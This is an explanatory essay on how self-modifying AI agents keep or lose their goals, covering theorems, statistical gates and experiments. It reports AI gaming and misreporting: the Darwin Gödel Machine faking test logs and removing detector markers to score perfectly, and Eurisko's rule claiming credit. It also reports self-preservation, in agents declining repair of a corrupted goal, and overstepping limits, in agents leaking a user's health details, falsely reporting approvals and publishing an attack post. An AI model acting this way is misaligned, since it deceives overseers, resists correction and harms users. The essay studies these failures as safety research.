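In the fine-tuning experiments, people chose the changes to the model. An agent that rewrites its own code or builds its own successor would choose the changes itself, and could reject any that altered its goal. A well-known argument holds that a capable agent would reject them, and this can be proved under the right assumptions. But the proof covers only changes the agent considers beforehand, not accidental ones.

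### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced systems of any design would try to preserve their goals unless their designers deliberately counteracted this tendency. An agent that can foresee, at least roughly, the results of its actions will see that its future actions will depend on its future goals. An agent that loves books, for example, expects more of them to survive if its future self loves books too, so it has a reason to keep that goal. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal.

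The book lover example comes from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's March 2008 talk. In it, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gives the agent the goal of burning books, and the agent then works against everything it used to want. Omohundro expected agents to study themselves closely before changing their own code, because a better algorithm benefits an agent for the rest of its existence, but a subtle change of goal does harm for just as long.

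He also expected an agent whose goals were implicit in complicated code to write them out as an explicit utility function, so that later versions would know which goals to pursue. An explicit function is easier to check and protect, but also easier to reverse by accident. A neural network that wrote out its goals this way might therefore lose whatever protection it gets from having its dispositions spread throughout the network.

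Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that an agent will preserve its utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function is zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent facing an enemy might make itself want revenge, even when revenge would harm its other goals, and reveal this to deter an attack. He thought the first two unlikely in practice.

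### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent can always keep its current one. It adds up the utility it expects in future, multiplying utility that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

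A self-modifying agent could score the future with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It could also assume that its present policy will choose its later actions, or recognise that a changed policy will. Everitt and colleagues studied three kinds of agent that differ on these two points.

Suppose an agent expects a total utility of 10 if it keeps its current utility function. It could instead adopt a new function that always returns 1,000. It would then have no reason to do anything useful and would score 0 on its original function.

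| Agent | Scores the future with | Assumes later actions come from | Value of staying | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future utility function | Either policy | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ignorant | The present utility function | The present policy | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | The present utility function | The changed policy | 10 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the hedonistic agent's optimal choice is to switch to a function that always gives the maximum score, whatever the agent was originally supposed to do. The changed agent might not care whether anyone turns it off. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep getting its maximum score, and might be hard to stop.

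The ignorant agent is indifferent between the two options because it doesn't account for how the switch will affect what it does later. It may switch or not, and it may damage its own hardware or leave it alone. Designers can build an ignorant agent by accident if they model the agent as separate from the world and unaffected by its own actions.

Only the realistic agent declines. The proof goes one step at a time. If the agent's present policy is the best available by the original utility function, it won't hand over to a successor that would act worse in some situation that could arise, because that would lower the expected total utility now. The successor is therefore also as good as possible by the original standard, and the same reasoning applies when it chooses its own successor. The agent can still make harmless edits, such as ones that speed up its calculations, and its designers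 don't have to penalise self-modification. Hibbard had already proved a weaker version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains.

The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own policy could lead to. A successor might act badly in other situations, and a hardware fault could put it in one. A realistic agent that leaves its utility function alone may still tamper with the information the function receives, for instance by altering the program that reports its chess results. Goal preservation can also block changes that the designers want. If they intend the agent's initial utility function to improve as the agent learns about people's values, a realistic agent has a reason to rewrite itself to stop learning. Christiano's basin of attraction avoids this problem only if the agent's current goal already favours correction.

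### When changing the goal pays

Everitt and colleagues assume that the world responds to an agent's actions but not to its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) drop that assumption in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* and develop Omohundro's third exception. They argue that an agent may serve its current goal better by changing the goal than by changing only its behaviour, because other agents may be able to see the goal itself. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner demands that the victim adopt different values. The victim can't comply by changing behaviour alone, because the scanner would detect the old values.

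Changing its goal then makes sense for an agent if it expects the change to lead to better results by its old utility function. This usually requires that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can observe at least part of its utility function. Promises are the most common example. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward for cooperating. Once she has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, and Alice can work this out in advance. If Alice can see that the AI has given itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she can trust it, and both are better off.

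In one of their stranger cases, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then manufacture green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

A series of sensible changes can also reverse the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser. To seal the alliance, both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. The quantities below are invented.

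| Decision | Goal that judges it | Result of refusing | Result of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the alliance | Paperclips | 100 clips, score 100 | 120 clips, score 120 |
| Adopt the third agent's values | Half clips, half tacks | 60 clips and 60 tacks, score 60 | 300 tacks and no clips, score 150 |

The agent agrees both times, and is right to do so by the goal it has at that point. It ends up with a goal that assigns negative value to the thing it was built to make. The result is the same as goal corruption, though not strictly an instance of it, because the agent decided on each change. The agent could have protected itself by also making itself refuse any later change that was bad by its original goal. That would have made it a less reliable ally, because its partners would know that it could still block changes on the basis of its old goal.

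Miller and colleagues expect an agent far stronger than everyone else to leave its goal alone, since it needn't care what others think of it. An agent with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes, and fierce competition among equals might lead an agent to give up almost all of its original goal. These are thought experiments, and they assume that agents can reliably inspect one another's goals. They show how much the theorem of Everitt and colleagues depends on one of its assumptions, but they don't refute it.

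### Agents that fall slightly short of the best choice

The theorem also assumes a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent falls slightly short. They assume that utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so the most an agent can collect is 1/(1 − γ). If its choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, the worst possible loss after t steps of self-modification is

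ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to that maximum. The formula makes sense if one looks at it from the first step. A loss of L that arrives t − 1 steps later counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · L today. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of ε today may therefore accept a change that will eventually cost it ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent can collect at most 100. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.5 after 500 steps, and the full 100 after about 920. The possible loss grows faster with heavier discounting, and with γ = 0.9 the agent could lose everything within 70 steps.

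The loss from a mistake in what the agent knows doesn't grow in this way. If a perfect maximiser's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 out of 100 with the same numbers, however long it runs. It still chooses perfectly according to its slightly wrong utility function, so it never adopts a successor that scores worse on that function. The losses from errors about how the world works, or about how much to discount the future, are also bounded.

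Even a capable system may not preserve its goals, because the guarantee of Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover agents that only come close to perfect maximising. Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases, however. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself at will and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would decay at anything near that rate. If the shortfalls were random and mostly harmless, the typical agent would do much better.

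### Changes that nobody chose

A dropped minus sign or a faulty memory chip can change an agent's goal without the agent's approval. A realistic agent has a reason to protect its goal from such accidents in advance by testing its edits, keeping backups and avoiding bad hardware, because a corrupted successor would serve its present goal badly.

After the accident, the agent reasons the same way but judges outcomes by a different goal. Suppose a fault replaces its utility function U with a damaged one, U′. Measured by U′, the agent expects 8 if it carries on and 1 if its operators restore U, so it declines the repair for the same reason that it declined the function that always read 1,000. The kind of agent that is best at avoiding changes to its goal is therefore also the kind most likely to defend a goal it acquired by accident. An ignorant agent would be easier to repair, since it sees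 no difference between being restored and being left alone, but it would also have more accidents.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), the environment can read and rewrite an agent's program, so the agent effectively dies if its program changes into something else. Ring and Orseau found that a reward-seeking agent comes to resemble one whose only purpose is survival under these conditions, especially if it can also control its own observations. An agent that knows it is exposed to accidents might therefore guard its code heavily even if its designers never asked it to.

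The sound agent's one good option is to install a repair that doesn't wait for its later consent. For example, it could store three copies of its utility function and, before every decision, overwrite any copy that disagrees with the other two. A damaged copy would then be replaced before it could affect any action, including an attempt to block the repair. A slower repair would give a corrupted agent time to look for the repair mechanism. Miller and colleagues predict that an agent whose goal had changed would spend resources looking for hidden mechanisms that would switch it back to an old goal. The method doesn't transfer easily to a trained network, which has no separate goal to copy, though its owners can keep old versions of all its weights.

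### How small risks add up

A self-modifying system might change itself a very large number of times. If each change has an independent chance p of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives n changes is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If each change an agent makes to itself has a one in a million risk of corrupting its goal, the chance of no corruption after a million changes is only about 37%. A check that catches 99% of the errors lowers the risk per change to one in a hundred million.

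| Risk per change | Number of changes | Chance of no corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million, with the check | 1 million | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million, with the check | 100 million | 37% |

Because the check catches 99% of errors, the system can make a hundred times as many changes for the same total risk. A second check that also catches 99% would multiply that number by another hundred if the two checks missed errors independently. But they may miss some of the same errors, perhaps because the same people wrote both. If half of the errors each check misses are ones that neither can recognise, the two together miss about 0.5% of all errors instead of 0.01%, and the second check only halves the risk.

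Dependence between errors can improve the odds of keeping the goal. If errors average one per million changes but come in clusters of a thousand, because the system reuses one faulty routine a thousand times, there is only one cluster per billion changes. The chance of getting through a million changes without an error is then 99.9%. Dependence is most harmful when an error disables the check itself. This raises the risk of every later change a hundredfold, and a system whose goal has already changed may have no reason to repair the check.

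The chance that at least one change corrupts the goal is at most the sum of the risks of the separate changes, whether or not those risks are independent. If each of a million changes carries a risk of one in a hundred million, the total risk is at most 1%, provided that the figure for each change is right. A system that expects to keep changing itself indefinitely must therefore make the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small, or reduce them to zero.

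### Proof before every change

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, whose attraction was that it would reduce the risk to zero. The machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite gives higher expected utility than carrying on as before, which includes continuing to search for better proofs. This rule also covers its utility function, which it can rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one.

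Agents that reason by proof have difficulty trusting a successor that reasons in the same way. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves building very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose a parent agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The parent can prove that the successor will act only on proofs. It also needs to know that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Let S be the statement that a particular action is safe, and write □S for "T proves S". For every action the successor might take, the parent then needs T to prove

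□S → S

This looks like a modest request, since all it asks is that T should vouch for its own proofs. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 forbids it in nearly every case:

if T proves (□S → S), then T proves S

So T can prove the statement "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves the action safe, a limit called the Löbian obstacle. If T proved that statement for every action, it would prove every action safe, including pumping contaminated water into the town, and would be useless as a safeguard.

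The parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. But that successor must in turn give its own successor a still weaker system, so a long line of descendants would be able to prove less and less. The parent could also check each of the successor's actions in advance, but then the successor could never do anything the parent hadn't already worked out, which defeats the purpose of building it. The problem remains for reasoners with limited memory and time, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to them too.

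The obstacle shows only that one very strict way of ruling out goal loss in self-modifying systems fails in its simplest form, not that these systems will lose their goals. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which recounts Armstrong's point, sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it knew what it would observe.

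Even if the logic caused no trouble, proof would leave two of the original worries unaddressed. A proof about a program doesn't rule out a memory chip failing afterwards. Nor does proof correct a utility function that already has the wrong sign. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function, so with the sign reversed it would adopt only rewrites proved to make things worse.

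### Tests in place of proofs

Nobody knows how to prove that a change to a large neural network is an improvement. Since 2025, several papers have examined what a developer can guarantee by testing changes instead.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep Schmidhuber's rule but replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The test must keep the sum of the risks small, so they give the k-th test an error allowance of

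δ / (k(k + 1))

These allowances add up to no more than δ, however many tests follow. If δ is 5%, the probability of wrongly accepting a change is at most 2.5% on the first test, 0.83% on the second and 0.045% on the tenth. The chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. The tests needn't be independent, as long as each is valid given everything that came before.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly proposed new settings for a numerical method. A rule that adopted any change that looked better on eight samples made at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The method with the error budget made none, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test of each change also made none, with fewer evaluations than the error-budget method, so the experiment shows the value of careful testing more than that of the budget.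 Wu and colleagues also used the error-budget method to choose between versions of an image classifier as training continued. It accepted a first change that raised accuracy by about 12 points, and rejected a second that had looked 0.4 points better in development but did no better on fresh images.

The shrinking allowances also make good changes harder to adopt. In one calculation, a test with a fixed number of samples detects a real improvement 29% of the time at the 5% significance level, but less than 5% of the time at the level allowed for the tenth test. To keep improving, the system must collect more evidence for each successive change.

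Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many safe changes a gate must reject to block unsafe ones, if it tells them apart by measuring some of their features. Safe and unsafe changes overlap on those measurements, so a stricter gate also rejects more safe changes. If the typical safe and unsafe change are one standard deviation apart, the best possible gate that lets through only one in a million unsafe changes accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones. In three systems that Scrivens cites, the gap was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. By the same formula, the gate would then accept fewer than two in a million safe changes.

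Scrivens shows that a gate can escape this limit by proving that each change it accepts is too small to make the system unsafe. Suppose that moving the system's parameters a distance x can't alter its behaviour by more than L · x, and that its current behaviour is at least m away from anything unsafe. Every change smaller than m/L is then safe. Such a gate accepted 35% of the safe changes to a small set of added weights in GPT-2, but that result relied on an estimate of L. Scrivens had a full guarantee only for systems with up to about 17,000 adjustable parameters. The method also needs an exact definition of "unsafe", which brings back the problem of writing down what people want.

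Another question is what the tests should measure. Agents that edit their own prompts and tools usually do so after failing at something, and a repair may break what used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition for adopting such an edit. Let Z be the share of tasks that the agent now fails and d the largest average change that the rule tolerates on the others. The edit is a net improvement if its gains on the failed tasks add more than

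(1 − Z) · d

to the average reward over all tasks. For an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, with d at 0.05, the gains must add more than 0.04. Cai and colleagues proved that the gains from successive edits accumulate if the tests hold the chance of error low enough. Their rule treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss, though, so it stops certifying improvements when the agent is nearly perfect. Measuring each edit's actual losses lets the agent get somewhat further.

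A self-modifying agent can pass its tests without cheating and still become less able to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) explain this using capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of models could label in every possible way. Curves with 100 adjustable coefficients can fit any pattern of yes and no on 100 points along a line, so a perfect fit to 100 points is no evidence that such a curve will get the next one right. An agent that keeps increasing its own capacity can always fit the evidence it has. They proved that a self-modifying agent keeps a guarantee of learning from limited data, whatever the data are like, if and only if the capacity it can reach has a fixed limit.

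One proposal is to accept an edit only if it reduces error on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a capacity limit fixed in advance. The margin also limits the number of edits. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best it could reach is 10%, and each edit must remove at least one percentage point, it can make at most 20 edits. The theorem concerns the worst possible data. In practice, very large networks often learn well despite having far more capacity than the theory would recommend, so crossing the limit removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily do harm.

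*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human correction. An agent whose capacity grows without limit may satisfy every correction people have given it without learning anything that carries over to new cases. People could then fail to repair a corrupted goal even if the agent never resisted.

### What the tests take for granted

All of these guarantees depend on something the agent can't change. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that an agent free to edit its own gate may have a reason to weaken it, and that anything protecting the gate would also need protection. They don't claim to have solved this problem. Still, protecting one small program is much easier than protecting every part of a system that keeps changing. Engineers could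 use error-correcting memory and several independently written versions of the program.

The tests also certify a score on a stated range of tasks, and an agent's goal can change in ways the score doesn't reflect. A statistically rigorous gate that measured only whether programs ran could have accepted the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code.

A gate also cannot correct the objective it uses. If someone had reversed the sign in the waterworks' evaluator, a budget of 5% would give 95% confidence that every change the system adopted made the water worse.

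## What self-modifying programs have done in practice

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had to protect an evaluator from the program it was evaluating. His program, Eurisko, looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. It used rules of thumb, which it stored in the same form as its other concepts, so some of its rules could create and edit other rules. Each rule had a number for its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery, and Eurisko relied more on rules with a high worth.

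One of the rules that Eurisko created soon had almost the highest worth possible. Lenat couldn't see why at first, but then found that the rule looked for valuable discoveries made by other rules and added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could reach all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat wrote. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't change it.

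Lenat also described a rule that called for deleting every rule the machine had made. That rule happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

These two accidents show different ways a self-edit can go wrong. An edit can stop a program from doing its job, as the deleting rule might have done. It can also leave the program working but pursuing a different goal, as when Eurisko favoured a rule for taking credit. Later systems also drift, which means their behaviour moves away from what people intended through changes that each seemed useful at the time.

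A program that generates many rules and keeps those with the highest scores will keep any rule that raises its own score, however the rule does so. This happened in Eurisko without any desire for credit, and the same process can produce this failure in much newer systems.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would adopt a change to its own code only after proving it useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system improves a coding agent, a Python program built around a language model. The agent edits this program, while the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed. The first version of the agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

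In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A separate model usually reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new version on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. A version joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code.

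The choice of parent favours versions that score well and have few descendants. The researcher Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule. The chance of selection is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here s is the share of tasks the version solves and c is its number of children. A childless version that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent as a childless version that solves a fifth. Once the stronger one has nine children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Weak versions therefore always keep some chance of becoming parents. This proved useful because the line that led to the best agent twice went through a version that scored worse than its parent.

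Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent went from solving 20% to 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it went from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits were sensible and modest, such as adding a tool that replaces one exact piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, or a procedure that makes several attempts and picks the best. The agent couldn't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the system had a protected part, as Eurisko eventually did.

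### Half the edits broke the agent

Zhang and colleagues published the logs of their runs, and Rong He used them to count how often an attempted edit produced a working agent. The agent edited itself in the main runs, while in comparison runs the original agent edited all of its descendants.

| Benchmark | Agent edits itself | Original agent edits its descendants |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 49% | 33% |
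| Polyglot | 75% | 23% |

On SWE-bench, the agent that edited itself became slightly more reliable at making those edits, with its success rate rising from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. The fixed editor's rate fell from 42% to 23% as its descendants grew less like the program it started with. An agent that changes along with the program it edits evidently has an advantage, but this result is about whether an agent still works after an edit and doesn't show that better agents think of better edits.

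In the main SWE-bench run, about 40 of the 80 attempts therefore produced a broken agent, which the system discarded. Yudkowsky expected several dozen unrecoverable crashes before any error that ruined a system's goals, and that guess looks good for a single run. But the tests measured only programming, so they would have missed most other changes.

The edits that worked were less purposeful than the rising scores suggest. Rong He checked whether an edit prompted by one failure repaired that failure more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, while about 16 would have done so by chance. A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six others. In a simulation where edits had no effect on average, selection from the archive still produced a best score of about 51%, compared with 50% in the real run.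 Luck and selection would be enough to explain the rising scores, though other explanations remain possible.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed itself with little idea of what the changes would do and relied on an outside test to judge them, so the theory of goal preservation doesn't describe it. Nothing, including the agent itself, protected whatever the test didn't measure.

### Edits that run but behave differently

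An edit can also slightly change what an agent does while the agent still runs and passes its tests. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how well tests catch such edits in mini-swe-agent, a small open coding agent. They asked GPT-5.4 to revise eight parts of the agent's harness for ordinary reasons such as speed, shorter output or robustness. Half of the requests called for edits that preserved the agent's behaviour, and half for similar-looking edits that changed it. After two people checked the results, 470 edits remained, of which 217 changed behaviour.

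The agent's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of those 217. They caught one in 38 in the part that calls the language model. A test suite generated by Cheng and colleagues' method rejected 59.9%, but it also rejected 4% of the harmless edits.

One of the edits made the code that runs commands return early, which is a common way to save time. The revised code checked whether the agent had signalled that it was finished, but only after a command failed, so submitting work successfully no longer ended the agent's session. Such an edit does not look dangerous, but later edits would build on the changed program.

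GPT-5.4 made these changes on request, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent makes them by accident. It shows that a passing test suite is weak evidence that an edit preserved behaviour. I would call this drift if it happened unnoticed in a real agent, although somebody would probably notice a few of the faults quickly, such as the session that doesn't end.

### Agents that met a bad rule in their own instructions

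Loosemore and others expect a capable machine to notice its own mistakes. Rong He ran a small direct test of this with Qwen3-4B, a language model that fits on a laptop. The model answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short page of instructions. It could rewrite that page after seeing a question it had got wrong and the right answer. In one version, the page contained planted errors. One was a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and another was a rule to write counts in words, which the marking scheme treated as wrong.

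When a rounding failure prompted the revision, the model repaired the fault in five of six cases by limiting the rounding rule to questions that asked for rounding. None of the twelve revisions prompted by a number written in words fixed the problem with the other rule. In six cases, the model blamed the failure on not following the rule, although it had followed it. Two revisions stated the bad rule more firmly.

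The instructions for revising may have contributed, because they told the model to keep the rules about answer format. When Rong He relaxed that requirement, the model removed the problem in one case out of eleven. The model is small, and a stronger one would probably do better. Still, it treated its own answer as the mistake instead of the rule, so the error in its instructions remained even after it had looked directly at the evidence.

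When the model revised a page with no errors, the score fell by 19 percentage points on average, and only 4 of 27 revisions improved it. Many of the revisions changed a line that told the model to reason briefly and finish with an answer in a set form. The model then ran out of space or answered in a form the marking program didn't accept. In a later experiment, the model couldn't edit that line, and average losses shrank to one point or less. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the result fits Lenat's solution of preventing the program from changing a few essential things.

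### A perfect score without a repair

The Darwin Gödel Machine is also a clear case of a program pursuing something other than its intended goal. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, reports that the agent sometimes faked its use of tools. It wrote a log of a set of tests all passing, although it had never run them. The log became part of the model's input, and the agent later took it as proof that its code worked.

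Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault and gave it a new score to improve. Whenever the agent really used a tool, the program added special markers to the log. If the same markers appeared in text that the model wrote itself, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each version could score up to one point per task for showing no imitation, and up to one more for really using tools throughout. The system ran for 150 rounds and tested each version on three tasks.

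One version legitimately reached an average of 1.67 by improving the records of tool use and removing faked calls from the output. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits because it stopped writing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector could then find nothing, and the agent could still fake tool calls.

The edit looks like routine cleanup. It replaced the markers with a neater record of each tool call, with the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The agent couldn't see the code that checked for faked calls, so it may not have known that the change would raise its score. But Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the checking code visible, which suggests that it wasn't only due to chance. Either way, a process that chooses parents by score would have favoured the version that left the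 detector unable to spot faked calls.

People caught it because the archive records every change, so they could read what the edit had done. The example is good evidence for both sides of the debate, because the fault was easy to find in the code but the score meant to reveal it was perfect.

### Drift through memory and practice

Agents that keep lessons from earlier work can change without editing any program code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful changes in agents that update their memory, tools, workflow or weights. In one test, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model worked through SWE-bench three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. In another, a program searched for the best way to organise an agent's steps for writing code. The researchers then gave each agent requests for harmful software.

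| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful request succeeded, before | Harmful request succeeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies in memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The improved workflow wrote three answers independently and combined them, which is not sinister in itself. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, and for a harmful request that is often the most harmful one.

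A simulated customer-service agent changed much more suddenly. It behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. This was one simulated run, but it shows how a single lucky result can change an agent's later behaviour.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of misleading memories by hand and gave them to seven leading models. In one set, the memories showed a medical agent earning good feedback for reassuring people, and the agent then told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or their employer in about 72% of cases, and never did so without the memories. A reminder that the memories were "for reference only" reduced the rate to 51%. Because the researchers wrote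 the memories themselves, these rates don't show how often models would learn such lessons on their own.

Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in another acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, often because the tool had a security hole from the start. This is poor programming rather than drift in the agent, although it becomes more serious when the agent reuses the tool.

### When easy tasks teach the wrong habit

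*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple setting in which a lesson that is right for easy problems is wrong for hard ones. An agent can solve a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, which deducts 0.2 units from its reward, or with a coding tool, which deducts 0.7. A correct answer adds 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Because the tool deducts 0.5 more, using it on an easy problem is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2). On a hard problem, the threshold is 10 points (0.5/5.0).

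The agents worked through easy problems with a growing record of their past choices and rewards in the prompt. The researchers then tested them on hard problems. The agents' weights stayed fixed. Two of the four models had extra training to use the tool when appropriate, one on pairs of better and worse responses and the other by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at the start | After five rounds | Accuracy, at the start | After five rounds |
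|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on pairs | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The extra training helped at first, but both specially trained models ended slightly less accurate than the untrained one. Accuracy varied from round to round, so small differences between the final figures mean little, but the fall in tool use is much clearer.

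Calling this a loss of alignment is a stretch, since the agents had learned a bad habit that made them worse at earning the reward everyone wanted them to earn. In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and collusion was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion lowered the initial rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate climbed again as agents saw collusion succeed. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding. The agents learned from experience to do whatever was rewarded, so they could also drift back towards good behaviour if their surroundings rewarded it.

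### Rules that agents wrote for themselves

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) followed agents that were allowed to rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. Each agent was a personal assistant to a fictional user called Alice, with 89 files including emails, appointments and bank records. It did a series of ordinary tasks, received feedback and updated itself. The researchers then froze it and compared it with a copy that had never updated, using new tasks that an agent could complete safely.

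The updates raised the share of tasks the assistants completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. But the updated assistants failed the safety tests 316 times out of 720, while the unchanged copies never failed.

That zero comes from the way Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept only tasks that the unchanged agent handled safely, then had a program rewrite them up to five times to find cases where the updated agent failed and the unchanged one didn't. This method helps identify what can go wrong but is a poor guide to how often it does. Across all the candidate tasks, the updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%). The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find such differences.

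The rules the agents wrote are perhaps more informative than the rates. One agent, built on Grok 4.3, had learned to give Alice's family complete information when they were arranging a trip. It wrote itself an instruction to treat "identity, health, financial, insurance, and relationship details as shareable" in family coordination. Later, in a note about dinner, it told a friend that Alice had a gynaecological appointment that morning, and named the doctor. The request was for full context from her appointment details, so the agent wasn't acting against its instructions, but most human assistants would have left those details out.

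Another agent, built on Kimi K2.5, wrote that when a task needed approval it should "assume standard delegation thresholds". It then told a supplier that internal approvals were complete. A third wrote a tool that hid booking references only if the caller switched that option on. Each of these small, plain-language edits removed a safeguard because it had got in the way of an earlier task. The agents still tried to help Alice, but without some of the limits she would have taken for granted.

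Updating tools was riskiest, with failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. Failure rates also differed by model, with Kimi K2.5 failing in 60.8% of the selected tests and GPT-5.6 Luna in 30%.

### The OpenClaw attack

The best-known case outside a laboratory is much harder to classify. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the proposal was clearly the work of an AI, and that Shambaugh closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. It later posted an apology, but kept approaching other projects and blogging about doing so.

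The account appeared to run on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents. OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in files that the agent can edit. If those files included an instruction to fight back when people rejected the agent's work, the operator could have written it, or the agent could have added it after earlier disputes.

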